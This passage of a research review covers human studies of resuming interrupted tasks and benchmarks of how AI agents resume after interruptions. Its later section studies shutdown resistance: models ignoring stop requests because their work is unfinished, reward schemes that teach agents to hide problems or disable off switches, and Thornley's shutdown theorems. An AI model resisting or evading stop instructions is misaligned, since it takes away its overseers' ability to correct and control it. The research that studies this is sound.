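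A more serious problem is that recall and resumption seem to respond differently to the same conditions. If one tension drives both, whatever strengthens one should strengthen the other. Yet Zeigarnik's recall advantage came entirely from tasks that people felt indifferent to, a finding that van Bergen called very peculiar. People recalled the interesting tasks equally well whether or not they had finished them. But Ghibellini and Meier report that people resume attractive tasks more readily. The timing of the interruption also affects recall and resumption differently. Zeigarnik's participants were worst at recalling tasks she had interrupted near the beginning, but Ovsiankina's participants resumed such tasks at least as often as those she interrupted later.

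These comparisons are only suggestive. Zeigarnik did not report which people and tasks her figures on interest came from, so nobody can test them statistically. Still, the mismatch appears in the two studies that should have favoured the theory most.

### Do intentions stay active in memory?

According to Ghibellini and Meier, modern theories have replaced tension with activation. The central experiments are in Goschke and Kuhl's *Representation of Intentions* (1993). Participants memorised two texts that each described a simple activity, then learned which activity they would have to carry out later. Before carrying it out, they took a recognition test, and they recognised words from that activity's text faster than words from the other text. Psychologists call this the intention-superiority effect.

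The effect might have arisen only because people rehearsed the activity they were about to perform. To rule this out, Goschke and Kuhl prevented participants from studying one text more closely than the other or rehearsing it afterwards, and still found the effect. It also appeared when participants expected to have to recall both texts, which gave them a reason to keep both in mind. But it disappeared when they were only going to watch someone else perform the activity. This suggests the effect depended on intending to act, not just on knowing that the activity was coming up.

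Goschke and Kuhl concluded that intentions have a raised "subthreshold" activation in long-term memory. This might explain why people return to interrupted tasks they remember no better than finished ones. The extra activation could be enough to make people quick to notice a chance to resume, but too weak to change which tasks they list when asked to recall them.

The experiments do not show this directly, however. Participants had postponed an activity rather than broken one off, and the comparison was with a text they had only learned rather than a task they had completed. Meilan's replication, *Activation and Deactivation Processes in the Postponed Intention Paradigm*, comes closer because it also tested people after they had acted. The advantage appeared before they carried out the intention and was gone afterwards, as Lewin would have expected of a discharged quasi-need.

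*Controlling Intentions* (Bugg and Scullin, 2013) examined what happens when people have to cancel an intention. People work through a routine task, such as judging whether strings of letters are words, and press a particular key whenever a rare target word appears, such as "corn" or "dancer". The experimenter then tells them that the key-pressing task is over, and later shows them the target words again. People found it easier to stop if they had already carried out the intention than if they had never had the chance. If people kept pressing the key out of habit, those who had practised pressing it should have found it harder to stop. The result favours the idea that an unfulfilled intention persists, at least for a simple response to a word.

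The activation account's weakness is that it can fit almost any result for recall. If people recalled interrupted tasks more easily, the extra activation would explain it, and if they didn't, the activation could be too weak to affect recall. A good test would interrupt half of people's tasks, then measure recognition speed, recall and resumption in the same people. It would count against the account if they resumed the interrupted tasks but were no faster to recognise words connected with them.

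### How a suspended goal comes back

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, doubt that intentions have any special status in memory. Early computer models of problem solving kept goals in a "stack", with the newest on top. Completing that goal made the one below it immediately available. Altmann and Trafton argue that researchers first used the stack as a convenience, so they could study reasoning without also having to model forgetting. Later psychologists took it for a fact about the mind, which influenced how they interpreted the intention-superiority effect.

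In the alternative model, goals fade and compete with one another like other memories. The activation of a goal, m, is

m = ln(n ÷ √T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, T is the time since they formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Activation rises quickly while someone concentrates on a goal, and falls once they turn to something else. The most active goal directs behaviour, apart from random fluctuations.

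Suppose someone starts a puzzle and calls the goal of solving it to mind 20 times in the first two seconds. An experimenter then interrupts with a drawing task, and the person calls that new goal to mind 20 times too. The table shows the two goals when the puzzle goal is 100 seconds old and the drawing goal is 25 seconds old.

| Goal | n | T in seconds | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, shortly after starting | 20 | 4 | ln(20 ÷ 2) = 2.30 |
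| Puzzle, after the interruption | 20 | 100 | ln(20 ÷ 10) = 0.69 |
| Drawing, at the same moment | 20 | 25 | ln(20 ÷ 5) = 1.39 |

The drawing goal is now the stronger one. Waiting won't reverse the order, because both goals keep fading and the puzzle goal is always older. The puzzle goal needs a cue, meaning anything in the surroundings or the person's thoughts that they associate with the goal. If the sight of the puzzle adds 1.0 to its activation (an invented figure), the puzzle goal rises to 1.69 and takes over. The cue works only if the person noticed it together with the goal before the interruption, since that is when the association forms.

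The formula doesn't take into account whether the person finished the task. An interrupted task and a completed one are equally active if their n and T are the same, so the model gives no reason to expect a Zeigarnik effect. If people call a goal to mind more often the longer they work on it, completed tasks might even have a slight advantage. The absence of a general recall advantage for interrupted tasks is therefore a problem for Lewin's theory but not for Altmann and Trafton's model. They developed the model to explain how people keep track of their goals in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a pile of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and didn't design it to fit the recall result.

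The model also predicts that people will take longer to resume a task after a longer interruption, because the goal has faded further from memory. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) confirmed this with a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. People took extra time to retrieve a goal after an interruption, and the delay was greater when the interruption was longer or more complex. The time needed to switch between tasks could not explain the results. But this experiment measured how quickly people retrieved a goal, not whether they would have gone back to the puzzle by choice.

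Complex interruptions may affect recall too. Ghibellini and Meier describe a 1944 experiment by Prentice in which people recalled more completed tasks if they did a new set of tasks before the recall test, but more interrupted tasks if they read a book instead. Hays found a similar pattern in 1952 with simple and complex tasks. If interrupted tasks do have a small memory advantage, demanding work may remove it. However, these studies are weak evidence because they had only 20 and 27 participants.

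### Does resumption need a reminder?

Ovsiankina's records appear to contradict the cue model, because people often set out to resume before they had seen the unfinished work. In the cases she timed, they typically set out within 2 seconds of becoming free, compared with 15 seconds when they saw the work first. They were also more likely to resume (91 per cent against 63 per cent).

Seeing the work is unlikely to have put people off resuming it. Ovsiankina suggested that people with a strong wish to resume looked for the work at once, so only the less eager were still idle when they noticed it. If so, the two groups differed in eagerness from the start, and comparing them tells us little about the effect of seeing the work.

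One of Ovsiankina's participants reported not having thought about a picture at all during the interruption, and becoming curious about how it would look only on seeing it almost finished. Besides the work itself, finishing the second task, returning to the room, seeing the experimenter or talking about the task could also remind someone of what they had been doing. When Ovsiankina asked people to describe their tasks in order, they often went back to the unfinished one as soon as they reached it.

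But if almost anything in the laboratory can serve as a cue, these observations can't refute the model. The effect of delay is a little more informative. By the formula, a goal loses about 1.35 units of activation between 2 and 30 minutes, roughly twice the gap between the two goals in the example above. Ovsiankina analysed 321 open interruptions of tasks with a definite end. Counting tendencies to resume as resumptions, the rate fell from 97 per cent after interruptions of under 2 minutes to 79 per cent after 8 to 20 minutes, then rose to 93 per cent after 20 to 40 minutes. Few interruptions lasted that long, so the rise may be chance. Strong cues could also have made up for the fading, but in either case fading alone doesn't predict who will resume.

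*A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to intentions people have not yet begun to carry out, such as doing something when a certain object appears. The extended model fits the data from a well-known 1990 experiment, which suggests that one mechanism might cover both interrupted and postponed tasks.

The model's main gap is that it leaves out motivation. Unfinished and finished work lay on the same table in Ovsiankina's experiments, and both should have reminded people of the goals they had pursued. People could see that the finished work needed nothing more, but noticing that a task is unfinished does not explain why anyone would finish it, especially a dull laboratory task. In McGraw and Fiala's study, expecting payment for taking part made people less likely to resume, and payment probably did not change n, T or the available cues.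 A full explanation also needs to include what the person still wants from the task.

### Could the explanation be simpler?

People could return to interrupted tasks without remembering them better if the materials were in front of them, if they were bored, or if they thought the experimenter expected it. Ovsiankina's control experiments make it unlikely that any one of these reasons explains her results. People returned within seconds, rarely finished other people's work, and often went back to a task even after she had forbidden it. They also seldom repeated finished tasks, which counts against a general tendency to repeat any recent activity.

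The simpler accounts are harder to dismiss in a 1969 experiment by Malerstein, although it at first looks like the strongest evidence that resumption doesn't depend on recall. He interrupted 50 people on a puzzle by giving them a substitute task, then left the room and recorded whether they returned to the puzzle. The participants were hospital staff, patients with alcoholism, and patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that causes severe amnesia. According to Ghibellini and Meier, the Korsakoff patients resumed less often than the healthy participants, but some did resume, including patients who did not recall the puzzle.

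Every explanation can account for people returning to tasks they remember no better. In Lewin's theory, a quasi-need does not have to be conscious. Subthreshold activation is by definition too weak for recall. In the cue model, seeing the puzzle may remind people of the task even if a question about it does not. A bored patient may also pick up a puzzle with no trace left of the earlier attempt.

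The patients may have resumed the puzzles out of boredom, since they had 20 minutes to fill. Malerstein also mentioned that his manner or passing remarks might have influenced them. Patients who had forgotten a puzzle could hardly have gone looking for it, so they presumably came across it and started again. To show that the earlier attempt mattered, an experimenter would have to offer patients two equally unfinished puzzles, only one of which they had worked on. Adler and Kounin used this design with toy houses, and it would suit amnesic patients well. If patients preferred the puzzle they had worked on, even though they didn't recognise it, that would be strong evidence that an intention can outlast any memory of it that the person can report. Malerstein made no such comparison, so his result shows that people can take up a task they don't recall, but not that they do so because they once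 began it.

Two studies of other groups suggest that resumption depends on the ability to hold on to a goal. Drawing on Lewin's theory, Rickers-Ovsiankina thought that people with schizophrenia resumed less often because they could not form firmly separated tension systems, just as they struggled to keep up a train of thought or pursue a goal. None of the hyperactive children Chorus studied resumed, and he described them as very active but without direction in their movements, attention and work.

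The hyperactive children did not resume the task. If an idle moment and materials within reach were enough to bring people back, restless children should have been among the first to return. But the study had only nine children, and four of them resumed, so at most five can have been hyperactive. The hyperactive children may also have found something more interesting to do.

Together, the three studies don't convincingly show that people can resume tasks without recall but not without the ability to maintain goals. Ghibellini and Meier conclude that resumption requires this ability, but the groups did different tasks under different conditions, and even the Korsakoff patients resumed less than healthy people. Illness, life in a hospital or indifference to the experimenter's tasks could have lowered resumption among the people with schizophrenia without affecting their ability to maintain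 a goal. A convincing comparison would measure recall and resumption in all the groups, using the same task.

### Unfinished work in free time

Unfinished tasks can also intrude on people's thoughts when there is no chance to resume them. Many of Ovsiankina's participants told her that the unfinished work kept annoying them after they got home. These intrusions are closer than the recall ratio to what most people now mean by the Zeigarnik effect, and they are the subject of the 2026 meta-analysis by Wendsche and colleagues.

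A link between unfinished work and thinking about work in the evening would not show that people recall unfinished tasks better, or that unfinished tasks cause the thoughts. Zeigarnik decided which tasks each person would finish, but nobody assigns unfinished work to employees at random. A heavy workload or a worrying deadline could leave people with more unfinished tasks and also make them think about work in the evening. Following the same employees from week to week helps rule out lasting differences in personality, but a bad week can still affect both how much they finish and how much they think about work.

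Intrusive thoughts might lead people to resume a task, as when someone opens a laptop on a Sunday to stop worrying about a report. But people can also resume a task without such thoughts, as did the participant who forgot about the picture until it came into view. Making a specific plan even seems to reduce the thoughts while making people more likely to finish the task.

### Which explanations survive?

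Lewin's original theory, in which one tension drives both memory and action, does not hold up. A narrower version is still plausible, in which an intention gives people a motive to finish that lasts until they get what they wanted. The cue model leaves out this motive but offers the realistic account of forgetting that Lewin's theory lacks, so the two are more useful together. On the combined view, people resume a task when something reminds them of it, they see that it is unfinished, and they still want the result. Persisting activation could make the reminder more effective, but nobody has shown that it does for interrupted tasks. Boredom and the wish to please the experimenter probably also raise resumption rates in many experiments, particularly those with long waits and the experimenter in the room.

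An experimenter could test the combined view by varying the reminder and the motive separately. Everyone would be interrupted on the same task. The experimenter would leave the materials in sight for half of them, and tell half of each group that someone else has already produced the result. If reminders matter, people should resume less often when the materials are out of sight. If the motive matters, they should resume less often when the result is no longer needed, even with the unfinished work in front of them.

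## Do AI agents return to a task after an interruption?

AI agents often go back to an interrupted task when their instructions tell them to, but some do so unreliably. In the most direct test, five commercial voice agents resumed 74 per cent of the time on average after a pause and 49 per cent after a question. In nearly every test, though, researchers either told the agents to resume or made going back part of the assignment. A high rate therefore shows that an agent can keep track of unfinished work and follow instructions, but not that it would go back without being asked.

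### Voice agents interrupted in the middle of a report

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that can listen while they speak. A simulated user asked for information, and the agent fetched it with a tool and began to read out a five-item report. The user then interrupted, either to ask for a pause or to ask a follow-up question. Each agent faced 20 interruptions of each kind. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, included an instruction to resume unfinished reports.

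An agent counted as resuming if it carried on with the report. It failed if it started over from the first item or wrongly claimed that the user had already heard everything. He and colleagues also measured omissions, the share of items that the user never heard in full. Suppose the user interrupts a five-item report after two items. An agent that carries on with the fourth and fifth has resumed but has omitted the third, or 20 per cent of the items. An agent that starts over and reads all five has failed to resume, although the user hears everything.

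| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Omitted after a pause | Omitted after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |

Resumption rates varied widely between agents. GPT Realtime 2 almost never resumed, and without it the averages rise to 91 per cent after a pause and 61 per cent after a question. The rates for individual agents are also imprecise because each is based on only 20 cases per condition. Grok's 55 per cent, for example, could reflect a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters. But all five agents resumed less often after a question than after a pause, so that difference is probably real.

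Every agent answered the question, so none had missed what the user said. He and colleagues suggest that a pause makes it clearer that the user wants the rest of the report, while a question gives the agent a second goal. The user's return after a pause may also cue the agent to resume. After a question, the agent's only cue is the end of its own answer.

Gemini resumed 90 per cent of the time after a pause but still omitted 43 per cent of the items. One likely reason is that an agent can send speech to the user's device before the device plays it. When the user interrupts, the device discards whatever it hasn't played. An agent that treats everything it has sent as heard will then skip items the user missed, no matter how strongly it tends to return to the task.

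In another part of the test, the simulated user made five requests and then changed them while the agent's tools were still running. With no change, the agents reported all the required results in 80 per cent of cases on average. When the user added a sixth request, that average fell to 59 per cent. Each agent reported the added result at least 75 per cent of the time, but the agents tended to leave out results from the original requests.

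Sometimes the user withdrew one of the five requests instead. GPT Live, the best agent at resuming, dropped the withdrawn task in only 40 per cent of cases, while the others did so in 85 to 95 per cent. Withdrawing one request is milder than telling an agent to stop altogether. Even so, the result shows that a high resumption rate is not good in itself, because GPT Live often delivered something the user no longer wanted.

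### Answering the interruption and dropping the task

Two earlier studies tested whether voice models abandon their original task after an interruption. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 voice-model configurations a fixed series of steps to work through, such as those for processing an insurance claim. In some cases the user broke in with an unrelated request, such as checking unpaid invoices. The model passed if it dealt with the request and then steered the conversation back to the original task. Pass rates ranged from 65 to 90 per cent. The steps had to lead to an outcome, so returning to them was part of the assigned task whether or not the prompt mentioned interruptions.

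Salimi and colleagues used a strict test that scored only the model's next reply. A model failed if it answered the question about invoices and would have returned to the claim only one turn later. The scoring was even stricter when the user just said something like "mm-hm". To pass, the model had to continue its sentence from where it broke off, without repeating or restarting anything. OpenAI's GPT models did this 7 to 31 per cent of the time. Most people would not consider restarting a sentence to be abandoning a task, so these low rates are weak evidence that models fail to resume tasks.

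Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, counted cases in which a model responded to the interruption and never finished the original request, which they call objective displacement. In 200 interrupted conversations, it happened 16 times with Amazon's Nova Sonic 2, 16 times with Grok, 35 times with GPT-realtime and 64 times with Gemini Live. They mention no instruction to resume in their description of the method. The cue was the user's wording, which added to the original request, often with a word such as "also", rather than replacing it.

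These counts overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because a conversation entered the benchmark only after one of the models had appeared to fail on it. In the control experiment, Modi and colleagues took 48 of these conversations and gave the models the same information only after they had finished speaking. Failures of all kinds fell from 92 to 55. Some of that drop would probably have occurred on any second attempt, since the conversations were chosen for a failure on the first. But a 40 per cent drop is large and suggests that the interruption itself caused many of the errors.

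### Navigation with the instruction repeated

In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that navigate simulated indoor scenes. In one example, an agent has to fetch food from a refrigerator, then fetch a book, then do a third task. While fetching the food, it receives a more urgent instruction to organise the cabinets. It finishes with the food, organises the cabinets and then goes on to the book.

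The benchmark, called PIFR, has three patterns of interruption. A single interruption inserts one new series of tasks, while repeated interruptions insert two at different points. In the nested pattern, a second interruption comes during the first, so the agent has to finish the second inserted series, then the first, then the original tasks. The agent succeeds at a task if it stops within 25 centimetres of a spot from which the target is visible.

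The table shows success rates for Liu and colleagues' method, PIFR-Rank, on the kinds of targets that appeared in its training. The first figure is for the first task after a return, and the figure in brackets is for all tasks.

| Source of the tasks | Single | Repeated | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SG3D (described objects) | 31% (27%) | 25% (17%) | 13% (19%) |
| HM3D-OVON (object categories) | 49% (52%) | 46% (48%) | 50% (47%) |
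| GOAT-Bench (categories, descriptions or pictures) | 58% (50%) | 55% (44%) | 60% (50%) |

In six of the nine comparisons, the agent did better on the task after a return than on tasks in general. The low scores therefore seem to come mainly from the difficulty of finding things, not from the interruption. Repeated interruptions did not consistently lower success. Between the first return and the second, success fell from 54 to 39 per cent on HM3D-OVON tasks but rose from 44 to 66 per cent on GOAT-Bench tasks.

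PIFR cannot show whether an agent returns to a task by itself, because the benchmark repeats the instruction for the next task when it is time to resume. The agent doesn't have to remember that it still has to find a book, or work out which of two suspended series comes first. PIFR also interrupts the agent only between tasks, never during one. It is as if Ovsiankina had handed her participants the next puzzle in a series and told them to start. The benchmark therefore tests only whether the agent can find the target from wherever the interruption has left it.

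### When the interruption changes the task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies interruptions that alter the task itself. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map. The researchers first let an agent work on an initial request and counted its actions. Then they replayed the run, stopped it after 60 per cent of those actions and inserted a message from the user.

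The message added a missing detail, revised a wrong one, or retracted an unnecessary one. Nobody told the agents to resume, and they had no other task to return to, because the user still wanted one task done and had only changed what it was.

Zou and colleagues report the results as a success curve, SR(k):

SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions of the interruption ÷ all tasks

If an agent completes 33 of the 165 tasks within five actions of the message and 66 within ten, SR(5) is 20 per cent and SR(10) is 40 per cent. A curve that rises steeply at first means the agent adapts quickly, and the height at which the curve flattens is the share of tasks the agent eventually completes.

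For all six models, completion rates rose quickly up to about ten actions and then flattened, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then seldom did so later. After additions, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50 per cent of the tasks within ten actions and 55 per cent within 30. Mistral Large 3, the weakest model, reached 23 per cent.

Zou and colleagues also ran the agents without the message but still judged them by the user's final wishes. When the message would have corrected a mistake, most models almost never succeeded without it, so the agents that did receive it must have used it. The study did not test agents that got the complete request from the start, so it is unclear how many of Opus's failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the tasks.

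Zou and colleagues conclude that even capable agents often carry on with outdated assumptions. In their example, an agent comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University has already entered a starting point on the map when the user asks it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent takes in the message but leaves the old address in the "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the field and recalculates the route before answering. The example is convincing, but they don't count how many failures were of this kind.

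Besides relying on stale assumptions, models can mishandle an update by doubting it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that some models did this when they received new information in the middle of their reasoning. Adding a short note, worded as if the model had written it, removed the doubt on two easier sets of mathematics problems, but errors remained common on harder ones.

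### Where an agent keeps its unfinished work

The map example shows that an agent can hold two conflicting records of the same task. A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay fixed while it works, so any unfinished work must be recorded somewhere else.

An agent's main record of its task is the context, the text that the model receives at each step. It includes the model's instructions, the user's messages and the agent's own earlier actions. Many agents also keep notes, such as a to-do list in a file. The environment also contains a record, such as a half-completed form or a program that doesn't yet run. In the failed map run, the context contained the new starting point and the web page contained the old one, and the agent based its answer on the page.

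A context has a maximum length, so the software that runs an agent may replace older text with a summary. If the summary omits a suspended task, and neither the notes nor the environment shows it, nothing is left that could lead the agent back to it. Passing a shop can remind a person of a forgotten errand, but a cue like that wouldn't remind the agent, because it has no record of the task.

Saving the record elsewhere can prevent such losses. *ADEMA* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents for long research tasks that saves its progress as it works. In one test, a deliberately interrupted run continued from the saved state and reached 89.0 per cent on a measure of completed output, compared with 89.6 per cent for an uninterrupted run. The software restarted the work, so the test shows that the record survived, but not whether the agents would have returned to the task themselves.

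### Instructions that are visible but not followed

Keeping the record in the context is not always enough. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting instruction, such as to use no commas or to end with a particular phrase, and then added more work to the same prompt. Nothing interrupted the models, and the instruction stayed in their context.

The models followed 86 to 89 per cent of the instructions without the extra work, and 67 to 72 per cent with five arithmetic problems added. Compliance stayed high for instructions that applied to every word, such as avoiding commas, and fell most for those that called for an action at the end. With one added problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with the instruction to end on a set phrase fell by 50 percentage points, although Mittal used only six prompts of each type, repeated three times.

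Ending a response with a required phrase resembles returning to a suspended task, since the model must do both after working on something else. Mittal suggests that the current task dominates the model's internal processing and weakens the influence of the earlier instruction, but she didn't test this directly.

When she put the instruction under a heading marked "important" and added a reminder at the end, compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. This comparison overstates the reminder's effect, because the new prompts also left out the original writing task, which gave the models less to do. The three models are also well behind current ones, so the study is better evidence that such lapses happen than of how common they are now.

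### Going back without a reminder

A more demanding test is to tell an agent in advance to switch back to another goal, then leave it to notice when to do so. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It could find out whether the fund had reached that size only by checking. It then had to return to the main goal unprompted and sell its high-emission shares.

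The agents returned to their original task less completely after a longer profit-making phase. GPT-4o mini showed substantial lapses after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with a profit-making phase of 64 rounds. The agents' most common failure was keeping shares they should have sold.

Arike and colleagues then tested why longer detours did more harm. When they replaced the detour with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the effect disappeared, so the amount of text between the instruction and the time to act on it was not the main cause. When they instead filled the detour with examples of the agent answering in nonsense, performance got worse as the number of examples grew. The agents seem to have copied their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this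 explanation is right, a detour harms an agent more by giving it a new pattern to copy than by making it lose track of its original goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and the two goals reversed. These models consistently identified when to change, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to act on it. In a harder version, the models took over from GPT-4o mini ten rounds after that model should have changed back. After the longer detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within another ten rounds. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, so identifying the task to resume was evidently easier than undoing the effects of the detour.

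These two studies come closer to spontaneous resumption than the others, because no message arrived when it was time for the agents to change back. But the agents had an explicit instruction to do so. They had also never begun work on the main goal, so the task was postponed rather than interrupted.

An experiment testing whether agents are inclined to resume a task would have to leave them free not to. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) provides half of the necessary design. Its agents ran continuously, with a lasting memory and no assigned task, so that the experimenters could see what they did unprompted. Adding an unfinished task to this setup would recreate Ovsiankina's free interval. A second group of agents that found the same half-finished files without having begun the work would provide the baseline that most of the human experiments lack.

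Even then, obedience would be hard to rule out. The original request normally stays in the agent's context, so an agent that goes back to the task may simply be following that instruction. Ovsiankina had the same difficulty with the people who helped her pick up paperclips. The experimenter could delete the request and leave only the unfinished work, or have the user mention that someone else has already supplied the result. None of these tests has measured whether an agent would still go back to finish under those conditions.

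## Does training to finish tasks make AI agents resist being stopped?

Rewarding an agent only for finished tasks gives it an incentive to keep working after being told to stop, but current agents seem to do this rarely. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), seven recent models received stop requests in the middle of programming work and on average ignored fewer than 4 per cent of them. In some of those cases, the model's stated reason was that its work was unfinished. The study did not compare models before and after training on task completion, so it can't show whether that training caused them to ignore the requests.

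### The incentive in numbers

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping when told, and that it finishes 90 per cent of the time if it ignores the instruction to stop. Its average reward is then 0.9 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, so over many such episodes of reinforcement learning it learns to carry on. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to survive and no developer intended it.

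Developers could reward the agent for stopping. With a reward of 0.9, the agent gets the same amount whether its user stops it or leaves it alone. With a reward of 0.95, it gets 0.05 more when it is stopped, so training favours anything that provokes a stop instruction, such as an alarming mistake.

The right reward for being stopped also changes from moment to moment. An agent one step from the end may have a 99 per cent chance of finishing, so a reward of 0.9 for being stopped still leaves it 0.09 better off carrying on. On a hard task with a 40 per cent chance of success, the same reward makes being stopped worth 0.5 more than working.

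Another option is to give no reward for work finished after a stop instruction. Even a reward of 0.01 for stopping then makes obeying the better choice. But the agent gets far more reward if the instruction never arrives, so training encourages it to prevent the instruction, for instance by hiding a problem that would make the user step in.

| Reward scheme | Stops when told | Carries on when told | Never told to stop |
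|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for finishing | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Also pay 0.9 for stopping | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Also pay 0.95 for stopping | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pay 0.01 for stopping, and nothing for work finished after the instruction | 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 |

These sums matter only if the agent receives stop instructions during training. If it never does, its response to them depends on how it generalises from what it has learned. Krakovna and Kramár modelled this case in 2023, assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have produced the right behaviour in training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to keep running, most of those sets favour continuing to run.

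Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because models learn general features of situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to follow instructions will probably follow a stop instruction it hasn't seen before. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but a habit of finishing tasks could generalise in the same way, and the argument doesn't show which habit would be stronger.

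### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed automatically compensating agents for the reward they lose when interrupted. A year later, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong instead looked for agents that learn as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to prefer sorting indoors, even though the person meant only to keep it dry.

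Orseau and Armstrong first treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. For a while, a substitute policy such as "stop moving" chooses its actions. What the robot learns from this depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, both estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

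Q-learning target = r + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next action actually taken)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

If γ is almost 1 and the robot carries one box per trip, going outside earns nothing in itself, but the best next action, carrying in a box, is worth 1. A forced shutdown is worth 0. Q-learning's target for going outside is about 1 in any weather because it uses the value of the best next action, even when a shutdown prevents the robot from taking it. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so its target is about 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, an average of 0.5. Since sorting earns 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change corrects Sarsa. When someone interrupts the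 robot, the update uses the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

The proof for these two algorithms assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them. Because the agent must keep trying every action, interruptions can't be certain while it is learning, though their probability may approach 1. The proof describes what the agent learns in the long run, not after only the first ten interruptions. It also assumes that the designers chose the right rewards for the task. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn in a much wider range of environments but is too complex for any real computer.

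They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward, can easily be made safe in this sense. This matters because reinforcement learning for language models generally adjusts behaviour directly too. Langlois and Everitt (2021) give part of an answer in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They show that when a method maximises total reward directly, as evolution strategies do, interruptions influence training like anything else that affects the total. The agent can therefore learn to avoid them, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance.

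Other researchers had suggested that Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruptions because Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning can learn about a better one. Langlois and Everitt found that this distinction doesn't predict whether an agent ignores interruptions, because one version of Sarsa learns about its own policy but still ignores them. They also point out that an agent that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself. The Q-learning robot doesn't learn to stay inside when it rains, so someone has to keep bringing it in.

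For language-model agents, much depends on how developers treat interrupted training runs. Scoring them as failures recreates the incentive to carry on. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving them out isn't neutral either. If supervisors mostly interrupt runs that are going wrong, the careless runs left in the training data are those that happened to go well, so carelessness looks more rewarding than it is.

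### Thornley's shutdown problem

An agent that knows people can switch it off may be able to plan around this, whatever algorithm trained it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

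The first two conditions together describe interruptibility. Thornley, a philosopher, proves three theorems that suggest interruptibility is hard to combine with the last condition. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will usually have one of these preferences, since exact ties are rare. (The payment of 0.9 creates such a tie, and any change in the agent's prospects breaks it.) More patient agents will sacrifice more now to control the button later.

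Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A stop request similarly gives an agent evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has another reason to comply. This is a good reason to doubt that the theorems predict disobedience. It is a weaker response to the worry that agents will prevent stop requests, because an agent that obeys them may still learn to avoid receiving them, much as an obedient dog may learn to eat out of sight.

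*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes to avoid the theorems by giving agents preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown. For example, an agent that makes money for its user would prefer a ten-step run that earns $3 to one that earns $1, but it would have no preference between either of them and a twenty-step run that earns $300. Thornley defines a lack of preference by the agent's behaviour. When offered a direct choice between runs of different lengths, the agent picks at random, however much better one of them becomes.

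Real agents rarely know when a shutdown will come. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a rule for such cases. The agent chooses option X over option Y if

Σ u(X, l) > Σ u(Y, l)

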